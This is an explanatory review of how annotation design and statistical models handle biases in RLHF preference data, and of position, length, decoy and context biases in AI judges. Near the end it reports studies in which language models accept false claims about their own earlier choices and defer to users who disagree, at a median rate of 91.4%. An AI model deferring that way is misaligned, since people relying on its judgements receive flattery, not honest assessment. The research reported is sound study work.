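Annotators should be able to answer "unsure" as well as "tie". A tie suggests that two responses are about equally good, while "unsure" means that the annotator can't tell. If an annotator without medical training chooses "tie" for two responses that recommend conflicting doses, the reward model may learn that a dangerous dose is as good as a safe one. An "unsure" answer lets the developer send the pair to an expert. If the developer drops these pairs, the dataset will contain fewer difficult prompts.

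Simulated annotators often use a fixed rule to make this distinction. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), the simulated labeller skips a query if both clips score too low to be informative, and calls the clips equal if their scores are nearly the same. Real annotators may choose either option because they are tired, so simulations can't show how often people would use these options well.

Some projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer the option they chose. This can distinguish a narrow preference from a clear one without many judgements of the same pair, but people may use the scale differently. *ResponseRank* describes several versions, including a slider from −1 to 1 and a task in which people sort items into tiers such as good, acceptable and dangerous, then say how large the gaps between the tiers are. All of these versions require more work from the annotator than a simple choice.

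Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Comparisons*, propose a different way to measure strength, called a distinguishability query. It has two steps:

1. The annotator sees two pairs, such as A and B, and C and D, and picks the pair that is easier to tell apart.
2. The annotator says which item is better in that pair only.

An annotator can be asked to choose between comparing A with B and comparing C with D. If they choose the first pair and prefer A, the developer learns that A is better than B and that the gap between A and B is probably larger than the gap between C and D. The annotator doesn't have to put a number on their preference and avoids the harder comparison.

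In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng and colleagues report faster learning on RLHF benchmarks where robots learn to move or manipulate objects. Their plain-language summary says the questions are easier for people to answer, but in the abstract they only expect a lower cognitive load, and neither text mentions a study with people. Benchmarks of this kind usually use simulated labellers that answer from a known score, so the results are better evidence that the extra information is useful than that people find the query easy.

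The method would also save less effort with long text, because an annotator has to read all four responses before deciding which pair is easier. With the same amount of reading, the annotator could answer two ordinary queries and give two preferences. People may also find a pair easier because they know the topic or because the responses look different, even if the gap in quality is no larger.

### Session length

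Shorter sessions reduce fatigue, but annotators then spend a larger share of their paid time on instructions and practice. If these take ten minutes, they use up a third of a half-hour session and about 8% of a two-hour one. Early answers may also be more vulnerable to sequence effects, as they were in Mathur's data, so very short sessions could increase the share of answers that are distorted this way.

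Draws and colleagues recommend telling people at the start how long the task is, because those who have already spent time on it may feel they have to finish even after losing interest. But the hurried brain-scan comparisons suggest that knowing the workload is large can also affect people from the start. Splitting the work into several short blocks and letting people stop after any of them might help with both problems.

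Little evidence supports a particular time limit when people compare long responses. Metz and colleagues treat the annotator's exhaustion as one of the conditions that produce an answer. A developer can record the time of each answer and its place in the session, then check when answers start to become less consistent.

### Repeating queries

Asking the same person the same question again shows how much of the data is noise, though it doesn't make the first answer more accurate. The repeat should come after enough other work, or enough days, that the annotator is unlikely to remember the first answer. Swapping the sides of the responses in the repeat also measures position bias. Changing the other items in a larger query measures contextual bias too, but a changed answer could then come from either bias.

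Repeats use up part of the budget, and a small number may give only a rough estimate of the bias. Suppose 200 pairs appear twice with the sides swapped, and annotators choose the second position both times on 30 pairs and the first position both times on 15. The estimated bias towards the second position is half of ln(30/15), or 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.66. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 0.21 to 0.49. It is therefore better to start by estimating the bias for the whole group than to judge individual annotators on a few repeats.

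### A pilot with two, four and six responses

Developers can measure these effects on their own material before collecting a large dataset. A suitable pilot could have 90 annotators and 36 prompts with eight responses each. For every prompt, the developer picks two responses, A and B, and puts the other six in a pool. A query with K = 2 shows only A and B. A query with K = 4 adds two random responses from the pool, and one with K = 6 adds four. Each query shows its responses in random order, and annotators rank all of them.

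Each annotator sees every prompt once, at one size, and answers 12 queries of each size. Across annotators, each prompt appears equally often at each size. This gives 1,080 judgements of A against B per size. If a prompt takes 30 seconds to read and a response takes 75 seconds, each annotator needs about 3.3 hours of reading time, spread over several sessions.

For 12 of the prompts, B is a copy of A with a factual mistake added, so the developer knows that A is better. For the other 24, A and B are ordinary responses, and the pool contains a worse version of each. Three days later, every annotator sees two queries of each size again, with the same responses in a new order.

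| What to compare | What it measures | Judgements | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people prefer the copy with the mistake, by size | Cognitive overload | 360 per size | 5 points |
| How often A beats B beside A's inferior version, and beside B's | Contextual bias | About 190 in each case, at K = 4 and at K = 6 | 10 points for the difference between the two cases |
| How often the earlier of A and B wins | Position effect | 1,080 per size | 3 points |
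| How often people repeat their choice between A and B | Consistency | 180 per size | 7 points |

The true margins would be somewhat wider because the same people and prompts contribute many judgements. The pilot could detect a decoy effect as large as the one in Eickhoff's document experiment, but could easily miss a five-point effect. Draws and colleagues advise deciding in advance what would count as bias, which also stops a developer from explaining away an inconvenient result.

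Ranking more responses at once can give more information per minute. If people stay equally careful and the responses are evenly matched, ranking four is worth about 3.8 separate pairs and ranking six about 7.1, while the reading takes only 1.8 and 2.7 times as long as for a pair. Suppose people prefer the copy with the mistake 10% of the time when comparing two responses (K = 2). If we treat any rise in errors as a fall in β, ranking four gives more information per minute than a pair as long as the error rate stays below about 18%, and ranking six does so below about 21%. But if rereading doubles the time for four responses, their limit drops to just over 10%.

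This calculation covers only random error. If people prefer A to B much more often when the query includes an inferior version of A than when it includes an inferior version of B, a larger query could keep producing the same mistake. The developer should then use pairs, or find a way to remove the inferior versions, even if ranking four responses is faster.

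## Can a statistical model correct the data after collection?

A developer who already has the data can't change the queries, but can change the model that turns the answers into scores. If the model has a separate term for a distortion, that distortion need not affect the outputs' scores. Whether this works depends on what varied while people were answering and what information the dataset contains.

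### A term for position

The simplest correction adds one number, b, to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + b, if A comes first

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) − b, if A comes second

A positive b means annotators favour the first answer. Davidson and Beaver proposed such a term in 1977, and sports statisticians use the same idea for home advantage. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives the example of taste tests, where people may prefer a sample simply because they tried it first.

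Suppose A's true lead is 1 and the order bias b is 0.5, both in log-odds. A's log-odds are then 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The average of the two is the true lead, and half the difference is the bias. If the order is balanced, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would recover a lead of 0.94, so adding an order term improves the estimate only slightly. The term matters more when the order is unbalanced. If two answers are equally good but one comes first in 75% of queries, the ordinary model gives that answer a false lead of 0.25. At 95%, the false lead is 0.45, nearly the whole bias.

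In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested position terms on AI judges. In one test, they swapped the order of the answers in only 5% of comparisons. A model that ignored both the order and the judge's identity became much worse at predicting people's votes, while models with a position term for each judge stayed stable. The formula for the human votes had no position term, so the test doesn't show how well the correction works on human labels.

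Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, did include a position term in a model of human judgements. Twelve annotators compared AI answers that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared, with the left-right order randomised. They could also choose a tie. The model gives each placement a strength v, which is the exponential of its score. If A is the answer shown first, the three outcomes have probabilities proportional to

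A wins: v(A) × exp(b)

B wins: v(B)

Tie: ν × √(v(A) × v(B) × exp(b))

where ν sets how readily people choose ties. With two equally strong placements, ν = 1 and no position bias, each outcome has a probability of one third. If b is 0.5, the first answer wins 42% of the time and the second 25%, with 33% ties. The developer can therefore correct for position without discarding the ties.

### When position and quality cannot be separated

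If a script always shows the old model's answer first and the new model's second, the log-odds that the old answer wins are s(old) − s(new) + b in every query, where b is the position bias. A real lead of 0.5 for the old model with no position bias predicts the same data as a position bias of 0.5 with no real lead, so collecting more queries in this order cannot separate the two.

The order doesn't have to be perfectly random to avoid this problem. For the case where each answer has its own score, Cai and colleagues prove that the data can separate b from the scores exactly when two conditions hold. The comparisons must connect all the answers, directly or through other answers, and at least one loop of comparisons must have a total other than zero. A loop starts at one answer and follows comparisons until it returns there. Its total is the number of moves from the answer shown first to the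 one shown second, minus the number of moves in the opposite direction.

A pair shown in both orders forms a loop with a total of 2. When the old model's answers always come first, every loop has a total of zero, even if there are hundreds of answers from each model.

Three answers can meet the condition without any swaps. Suppose A always comes before B, B before C, and A before C. If each is truly 1 point better than the next and b is 0.5, the observed gaps are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first two add up to 3, which exceeds the third by exactly b. But this calculation assumes that true gaps add up across pairs. They may not if people judge A and C by a different attribute, and the model would then count the inconsistency as position bias. Showing the same pair in both orders avoids this risk.

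Swapping only a few queries is enough in principle, but it makes the estimates less precise. With 10,000 comparisons of two closely matched answers, the 95% margin of error for both the gap and the bias is about 0.04 if half the queries are swapped and about 0.09 if 5% are.

In most preference datasets, each pair appears only once, so a single prompt usually contains no suitable loop of comparisons. The developer has to pool evidence across prompts, for example by fitting one score for each model that wrote the answers. Random order makes this possible because the answers shown first are, on average, as good as those shown second, so any remaining advantage comes from position.

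Search engines have the same problem with clicks. *Unbiased Top-k Learning to Rank with Causal Likelihood Decomposition* (2022) describes how a document's features determine its position, which then affects whether anyone looks at it. A high click rate can therefore reflect quality or placement. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains that shuffling the results separates the two effects. The same method works for rankings of several AI answers, with a separate term for each position.

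A single b also assumes that position matters equally for every pair. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, developed a chess model in which order effects can be larger for stronger players. In annotation, position might matter more for long answers than for short ones. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends the home-advantage model to other recorded variables, and a developer could use the same approach to let b change with answer length.

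If annotators' opposite biases cancel out, a shared b will be close to zero and correct almost nothing. Giving each annotator their own b solves this, but 100 evenly matched pairs from one annotator determine it only to within about 0.4. A hierarchical model helps by pulling uncertain individual estimates towards the group average. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a mental-health dataset labelled by clinicians, uses a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model with parameters for each annotator.

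### Noise that changes with query size or rank

The next correction lets the rationality parameter β depend on the number of items, K. In a best-of-K query, the probability of choosing A is proportional to exp(β_K × s(A)). The developer can set β_2 to 1 for pairs and estimate β_K for larger queries.

Suppose A beats B in 73% of pairs but ranks above B in only 65% of rankings of six. The log-odds are about 1 and 0.62, so if β is 1 for pairs, it is 0.62 for rankings of six. If the developer assumes that β is 1 for both, the answers to a prompt judged in sixes will seem closer in quality than the answers to a prompt judged in pairs.

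This estimate requires using the same answers at both query sizes, or assigning answers to the sizes at random. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people became less careful or the answers were closer in quality.

Annotators may also take less care as they work down a ranking. Hausman and Ruud (1987) proposed a model of ranked data in which the noise can differ between ranks. In the Plackett–Luce model, this means giving each successive choice its own β. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 for the second choice reduces the chance of a correct ranking from 49% to 41%. β may not always fall with rank, because people who pick out the worst answer early may place it more carefully than the ones in the middle.

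Published estimates of β for different numbers of AI answers are hard to find. Letting β vary with the number of answers corrects only for random error. It can shrink A's lead over B in a larger query, but it can't account for B overtaking A when a third answer is added.

### Scores that depend on the other answers

To explain a reversal like that, the model has to let an answer's score change with the other answers shown. Batsell and Polking described a general way to do this in 1985. The score of item j in a set S is

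u_j(S) = sum of v_j(T), over every subset T of the other items in S

The empty subset gives j's own score. A one-item subset gives a first-order term, the effect of that item on j. A two-item subset gives a second-order term, the additional effect on j when both items appear together. The probability of choosing j is proportional to exp(u_j(S)), as in the ordinary model.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the three main context effects in these terms. The values below come from the invented examples in earlier sections. Each assumes that A and B are equally popular as a pair and that one term causes the whole change.

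| Effect | Third answer | Choices with it (A, B, third) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | D, an inferior version of A | 60%, 35%, 5% | v_A({D}) = +0.54 |
| Similarity | C, a near-copy of A | 25%, 50%, 25% | v_A({C}) = −0.69 |
| Compromise | E, an extreme answer that puts B in the middle | 34%, 46%, 20% | v_B({A, E}) = +0.30 |

Choices show only how the answers' scores change relative to one another. In the attraction example, the data would look the same whether D raised A's score by 0.54, lowered B's by 0.54, or did some of each. With only three answers, first-order terms alone can also reproduce any pattern of choices, so identifying a true compromise effect requires more answers, shown in varied combinations.

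The general model also has far too many terms.

| Answers in the collection | Own scores only | With first-order terms | With second-order terms | All terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 333 | 2,304 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 3,820 | 10,485,760 |

Some of these terms are redundant, but even the first-order model would require each answer to appear in many different sets. This rarely happens in human preference data, because nearly every prompt has new answers.

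### Keeping the number of terms down

One solution is to calculate the terms from the items' features, so that a model can apply what it learned from one set to another. Pfannschmidt and colleagues proposed two neural network designs for rankings in 2018. The first, FETA, adds the average of an item's first-order terms to the item's own score. In their example, item a beats item b by 0.6 to 0.5 when the third item is c, but loses by 0.4 to 0.55 when the third item is d. The second, FATE, averages the features of the whole set and then scores each item against that average. The computation FATE needs grows in proportion to the number of items, whereas FETA's grows with the square. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) adapted both designs to queries where people can choose several items.

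FETA can't represent second-order effects, while FATE mixes effects of every order together. DeepHalo lets the developer set the highest order the model can include. The network turns each item into a list of numbers, and each layer then averages information across the set and uses the average to adjust each item's list. In the basic version, the first layer allows first-order effects and each further layer adds one order.

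Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on real choices of hotel rooms and of transport around San Francisco. They report the average negative logarithm of the probability each model gave to people's actual choices. The table shows the results on unseen data converted back into probabilities (geometric means), so higher is better.

| Choices | No context effects | First-order effects | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
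| Hotel rooms | 46.1% | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| Transport for shopping | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| Transport to work | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |

First-order terms account for most of the improvement. DeepHalo also fitted the shopping-trip data almost as well with second-order effects as with effects of all orders. If judgements of AI answers are similar, a developer may not need the higher-order terms.

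Part of the improvement can come from using features more flexibly. On a larger set of London journeys, the same measure is 42% for a simple model, 51% for RUMnet (a neural model without context effects) and 53% for DeepHalo. Differences between people can also look like context effects. If some travellers always drive, a second bus will take passengers mainly from the first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

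These experiments measure how well the models predict choices, not how well they recover an undistorted score. A chatbot user normally sees one answer, whose score when shown alone is v_j(∅). Choice data can't reveal this score directly, because a query with one answer offers no choice. The developer therefore has to choose a reference context, such as a pair or an average over randomly chosen companion answers. A text model would also have to detect the factual mistake that makes D worse than A.

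### Lowering the weight of suspect labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use an AI judge to identify labels that may reflect a cognitive bias, then lower β for those labels. Earlier methods had varied β with the annotator's expertise, the type of feedback, or signs of difficulty such as the time spent. Horter and colleagues instead look at the response the annotator chose:

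β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where D is the estimated probability that bias influenced the label, θ is the threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a D of 0.2 gives a β of 0.95 and a D of 0.8 gives 0.05. The actual settings were sharper. For the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so the method came close to deleting any label with a D well above 0.4.

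The first dataset, BRU, has 205 questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. The second, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers paired the correct or least biased answer to each question with a biased one, then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. For comparison, they repeated the training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, and with random values of β.

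| Model | Correct answers, CogBias | Correct answers, BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with fixed or random β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| Trained with β adjusted for each label | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The original model, before this training, answered 42.4% of CogBias questions correctly. The adjusted model scored 8.3 points higher than the original on BRU, but the test had only 21 questions and the difference was not statistically significant. Performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

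It isn't surprising that the fixed values failed, because a different fixed β changes the size of the biased answer's lead but doesn't put the correct answer ahead. If 75% of labels favour the biased answer, the ordinary model gives it a lead of 1.1. Weights of 0.05 for the biased labels and 0.95 for the others instead give the correct answer a lead of about 2.6.

All the labels for a question compared the same two answers, and each label's weight depended on which answer the simulated annotator had chosen, so the AI judge in effect overrode the majority. The results therefore depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 types of bias in CogBias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with β fixed at 1. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, the share rose by at most one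 point. Changing the ratio of biased to correct labels mattered less. The adjusted model gave 82.7% correct answers at 1 to 1 and 53.5% at 5 to 1.

Reducing a label's weight doesn't undo a bias that pushes most labels in one direction. If every annotator prefers the wrong answer, that answer still scores higher at any weight above zero. If the judge gives all the labels the same low β, the answer most annotators chose still scores higher. Its fitted lead also grows, because a model that assumes very noisy annotators needs a larger lead to explain a 75% majority. With β at 0.05, that lead would be 22.

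Unlike weighting, a position term subtracts the bias. If position alone makes two equally good answers split 62% to 38%, a b of 0.5 restores the tie. To get the same result by weighting, the developer would have to give labels for the favoured position 61% of the weight of the others, and calculating that figure requires already knowing the bias.

The judge in this method is given the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice. A gambler's fallacy may be visible in a response, but the text doesn't show whether an annotator chose a good answer because it appeared first. The method is therefore better suited to errors of reasoning than to position, sequence or decoy effects. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism. Most of their questions have a defensible right answer, but if annotators prefer a warmer reply to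 a more detailed one, the judge might treat their taste as a bias.

### What the dataset has to record

All of these corrections need information beyond the winner and the loser.

| Correction | What the dataset must record |
|---|---|
| Position term | The position of every answer, and how the software assigned it |
| Separate terms for each annotator | An anonymous annotator identifier |
| Noise by query size or rank | The number of answers, the full ranking and any ties |
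| Context-dependent scores | The text of every answer shown, including those nobody chose |
| Sequence effects | The annotator's previous queries and choices, in order |
| Checks for haste or fatigue | The time taken and the place in the session |

Easy pairs also get quick answers, so the developer should compare response times on similar pairs or against the same person's usual speed.

Public datasets differ in what they record. The main HH-RLHF files store each comparison as a "chosen" and a "rejected" conversation, with no annotator, time or original position, so nobody can fit a position term to those files alone. The Chatbot Arena contest data includes the left and right answers and the names of the models, which is enough to fit one position term shared by all voters, but it doesn't identify the voters. An earlier release of 33,000 Arena conversations also includes anonymised voter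 identifiers and timestamps, so researchers can study individual biases and partly reconstruct the order of each person's votes.

MultiPref records who gave each label and how long it took. Community Alignment keeps an annotator identifier and all four responses from each query, which makes it a better candidate for context-dependent models than a dataset of pairs. But it records only the favourite, and its sets of responses were not designed to test for decoys. Estimating a decoy effect would require finding similar sets with and without an inferior copy of one response, and assuming that they don't differ in some other way.

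## Do AI judges avoid these effects?

Unlike people, AI judges don't get tired, and they don't remember earlier queries if the developer sends each one as a separate request. But current judges still change their choices when two responses swap places, when the list gets longer, or when the surrounding text changes. These effects vary so much in size between models and tasks that no single figure describes AI judges in general.

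### Counting the reversals

Researchers measure position bias in a model as Koo and colleagues did in people, by showing the judge each pair in both orders. If the judge chooses the same position both times, they count the pair as decided by position.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model, for the same product, scientific paper or film. In the 27 runs with usable position records, the share of items decided by position ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. GPT-3.5 chose the second description about nine times in ten in one set of film summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B chose the first 92% of the time in one set of product descriptions. The runs date from January 2025 and used models that are now old.

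A much newer system reversed its judgements far less often. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. JEV compared pairs of survey answers, judging which explanation of interest rates showed more knowledge, or which prediction about the US debt ceiling expressed more uncertainty. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 8.8% of the interest-rate pairs and 8.5% of the debt-ceiling pairs.

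Most of the interest-rate reversals were close calls, where JEV's chosen answer had a probability below 50%. This was possible because JEV could also answer that the two statements were equal. Such cases made up a fifth of the pairs but 84% of the reversals. JEV's answer did not reverse for any of the 12,103 pairs where its confidence was above 95%.

The gap between 40% and 9% therefore doesn't prove that JEV is a better judge. Two competent descriptions of one product are probably harder to separate than a good and a bad explanation of interest rates. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that how close the two options are affects both a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people. To compare judges fairly, researchers need to test them on the same pairs.

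### Which way the bias points

*BayesJudge* (2026) makes such a comparison on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. The table covers only pairs where the judge's two verdicts conflicted.

| Judge | Pairs with conflicting verdicts | Chose second both times | Chose first both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |

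GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary here, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction for a model's bias on one task will work on another.

A judge can also reverse often without favouring either side overall. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on chat questions and found that the first response's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models generally did better than small, cheap ones, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both exceeded the paper's predicted limit of 5 points. This measure doesn't count reversals that cancel out. On the debt-ceiling pairs, JEV's average lean was 0.3 points, yet it reversed its choice on 8.5% of them. Random variation explains only part of that, since JEV made the same choice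 in 98% of repeated identical requests.

Scoring responses against a rubric doesn't remove the effect of order either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order of the rubric's criteria with a balanced one. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had the lowest average bias of the judges tested, switching to the balanced order changed the top-ranked response in 21 to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset.

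### Longer lists

Position had a small effect in one test where AI judges ranked five responses. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports 15,000 of these rankings, in which a response's chance of ranking first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place in the list. Without position bias, the chance would be about 20% in every position.

The effect was much larger when models chose products from a list. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), telling the models not to let position influence them weakened the effect, but the odds that Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product were still about seven times as high in the first position as in the reference position (a coefficient of 1.947).

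Adding options can also change the odds between the existing ones. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested this on JEV by adding options to questions with a correct answer. Every added option changed the odds between the correct answer and its main rival by more than random variation would. The shift grew with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from two to four had about the same effect as going from four to eight. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on two versions of an open model and found that added options changed the odds in both.

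When the researchers asked JEV a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the other options no longer affected the answer, but accuracy fell. Developers who score each response separately may face a similar trade-off.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) warns that position bias can look like a context effect even when researchers balance the order of responses. Suppose a judge choosing between three responses on content prefers A to B at odds of 2 to 1, whatever the third response is, but 30% of the time it picks whichever response comes first. With balanced order, those first-place picks give each response 10 percentage points. If the third response is weak and would win 10% of the time on content, A wins 52% and B 31%, or odds of 1.68 to 1. If the third is strong and would win 50% on content, the odds fall to 1.54 to 1, even though the judge's preference between A and B on content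 hasn't changed.

### Decoys and other context

The clearest decoy experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked both models to choose candidates for six jobs. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other had the reverse. The decoy had two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, so only the first candidate was better than the decoy on both.

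The researchers averaged the choices over every order of the candidates. In all six jobs, adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the candidate who dominated it. The same happened with GPT-4 in five of the six. Position bias can't explain the increase, because picking a position at random would give a candidate a 50% chance in a list of two but only 33% in a list of three. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect.

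These candidates were little more than pairs of numbers or qualifications, the format in which decoys work most reliably on people. Decoy tests that use long responses and the models developers use as judges in 2026 are hard to find.

Other kinds of context can affect models' choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. The average model chose the premium version more than twice as often when the prompt suggested an indulgent purchase as when it suggested a practical one. Using larger models or step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce the effect. The effect may be reasonable, since someone buying a treat may well want the better product.

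Sun and colleagues also found that context attached to earlier items in a prompt changed the model's choice on a later, neutral question. AI judges can therefore show sequence effects when a developer puts several comparisons in one prompt. Sending each comparison in a separate request avoids this.

### Telling a judge that it chose the other response

After the choice-blindness experiment on people, Wu tested fifteen language models. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu's next message calmly told the model that it had chosen the other response, for example by congratulating it on preferring response A when it had chosen B, and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

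Wu repeated the test but had the models give only a letter as their first answer, so the conversation contained no earlier reasoning. Acceptance of the false statements rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly all of them. Wu concludes that some models notice the error only by comparing it with their own earlier text. But the letter was still in the conversation, so a model that accepted the statement may have been going along with the user rather than failing to find its earlier choice.

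Models also often accepted the user's view when the user openly disagreed with them. When the user correctly named the model's choice but said the other response was much better, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models with valid results for this condition.

This figure isn't comparable to the 91% of swaps that people missed, although the two are close. The people saw one response with no label, and nobody pressed them to change their minds. Even the calm version was a different task, since the models had both responses and their own first answer. The models' results matter mainly if a developer asks a judge to review its verdicts or discuss them with another model.

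### People and models on the same task

A few experiments gave people and models the same task and used the same measure.

| Task and measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing AI answers in both orders: share of pairs where the judge chose its more favoured position both times | 20% | 17% for GPT-4, 32% for Vicuna |
| Comparing AI responses: how often the longer one won | 60.2% | 64.9% on average |
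| Comparing product descriptions: how often GPT-4's beat a person's | 36% | 77 to 95% |

The position figures come from a 2023 study of 16 models by Koo and colleagues. Only GPT-4 had a lower figure than people. When the researchers added a false claim that 85% of people preferred one response, human judges chose that response 47% of the time, Vicuna chose it 81% of the time, and GPT-4 almost never did. Models can therefore be either more or less suggestible than people. But the human judges saw only a sample of the pairs, and the models are too old to show how current AI judges compare with people.

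The length figures are from *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of twelve judges in several languages. Longer responses may also have had better content, so the 60.2% doesn't measure human bias, but the judges chose them more often than people did on the same comparisons. When the order of the two responses was swapped, the judges kept their verdict only 64.8% of the time on average. They chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. *PRIMEAPE* gives no matching figures for people.

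The largest difference is in the product descriptions from Laurito's experiment. Every model preferred GPT-4's descriptions to those written by people, while the human judges usually preferred the human ones.

### Cheap repeats and shared errors

A model can judge each pair in both orders cheaply. Denney and DiGiuseppe paid about $0.012 per 1,000 decisions, so having JEV judge all 28,040 interest-rate pairs a second time would cost about 34 cents. Long responses and models that write out their reasoning cost more. But a person would have to be paid to read everything again and might remember their earlier choice, which a model given a separate request would not.

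The developer still has to decide what to do with pairs whose verdict reverses when the order is swapped. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 as its judge and counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders. This prevents position from deciding the winner, but throwing away the other pairs would remove mostly close calls. Keeping both verdicts shrinks the fitted gap instead. If position decides 40% of pairs and A wins 80% of the rest, A's overall share is only 68%, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial so that researchers can model this shrinkage.

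Swapping the order of two answers doesn't remove a judge's bias towards a kind of response. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content in every pair tested, and it always preferred a formatted answer to an unformatted one. A judge like this can look reliable because it gives the same verdict in both orders, even though it is rewarding style.

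People have such biases too, but these vary from person to person. Suppose annotators' biases towards elaborate answers average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. If 100 randomly chosen annotators each label the same number of pairs, their average bias will typically be within about 0.05 of zero. A single model with a bias of 0.5 will still have that bias after a million labels. Using many people helps less if they share a bias.

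Using several models helps less than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI judges. The number of independent votes they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. Some of this correlation may come from ambiguous items that people would also get wrong, and the figure can't show whether nine people would have done better.

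Choosing judges from different companies may not remove a shared preference. In Laurito's experiment, models from several developers all favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, and Żatuchin found no clear sign that models preferred their own writing to other models'.
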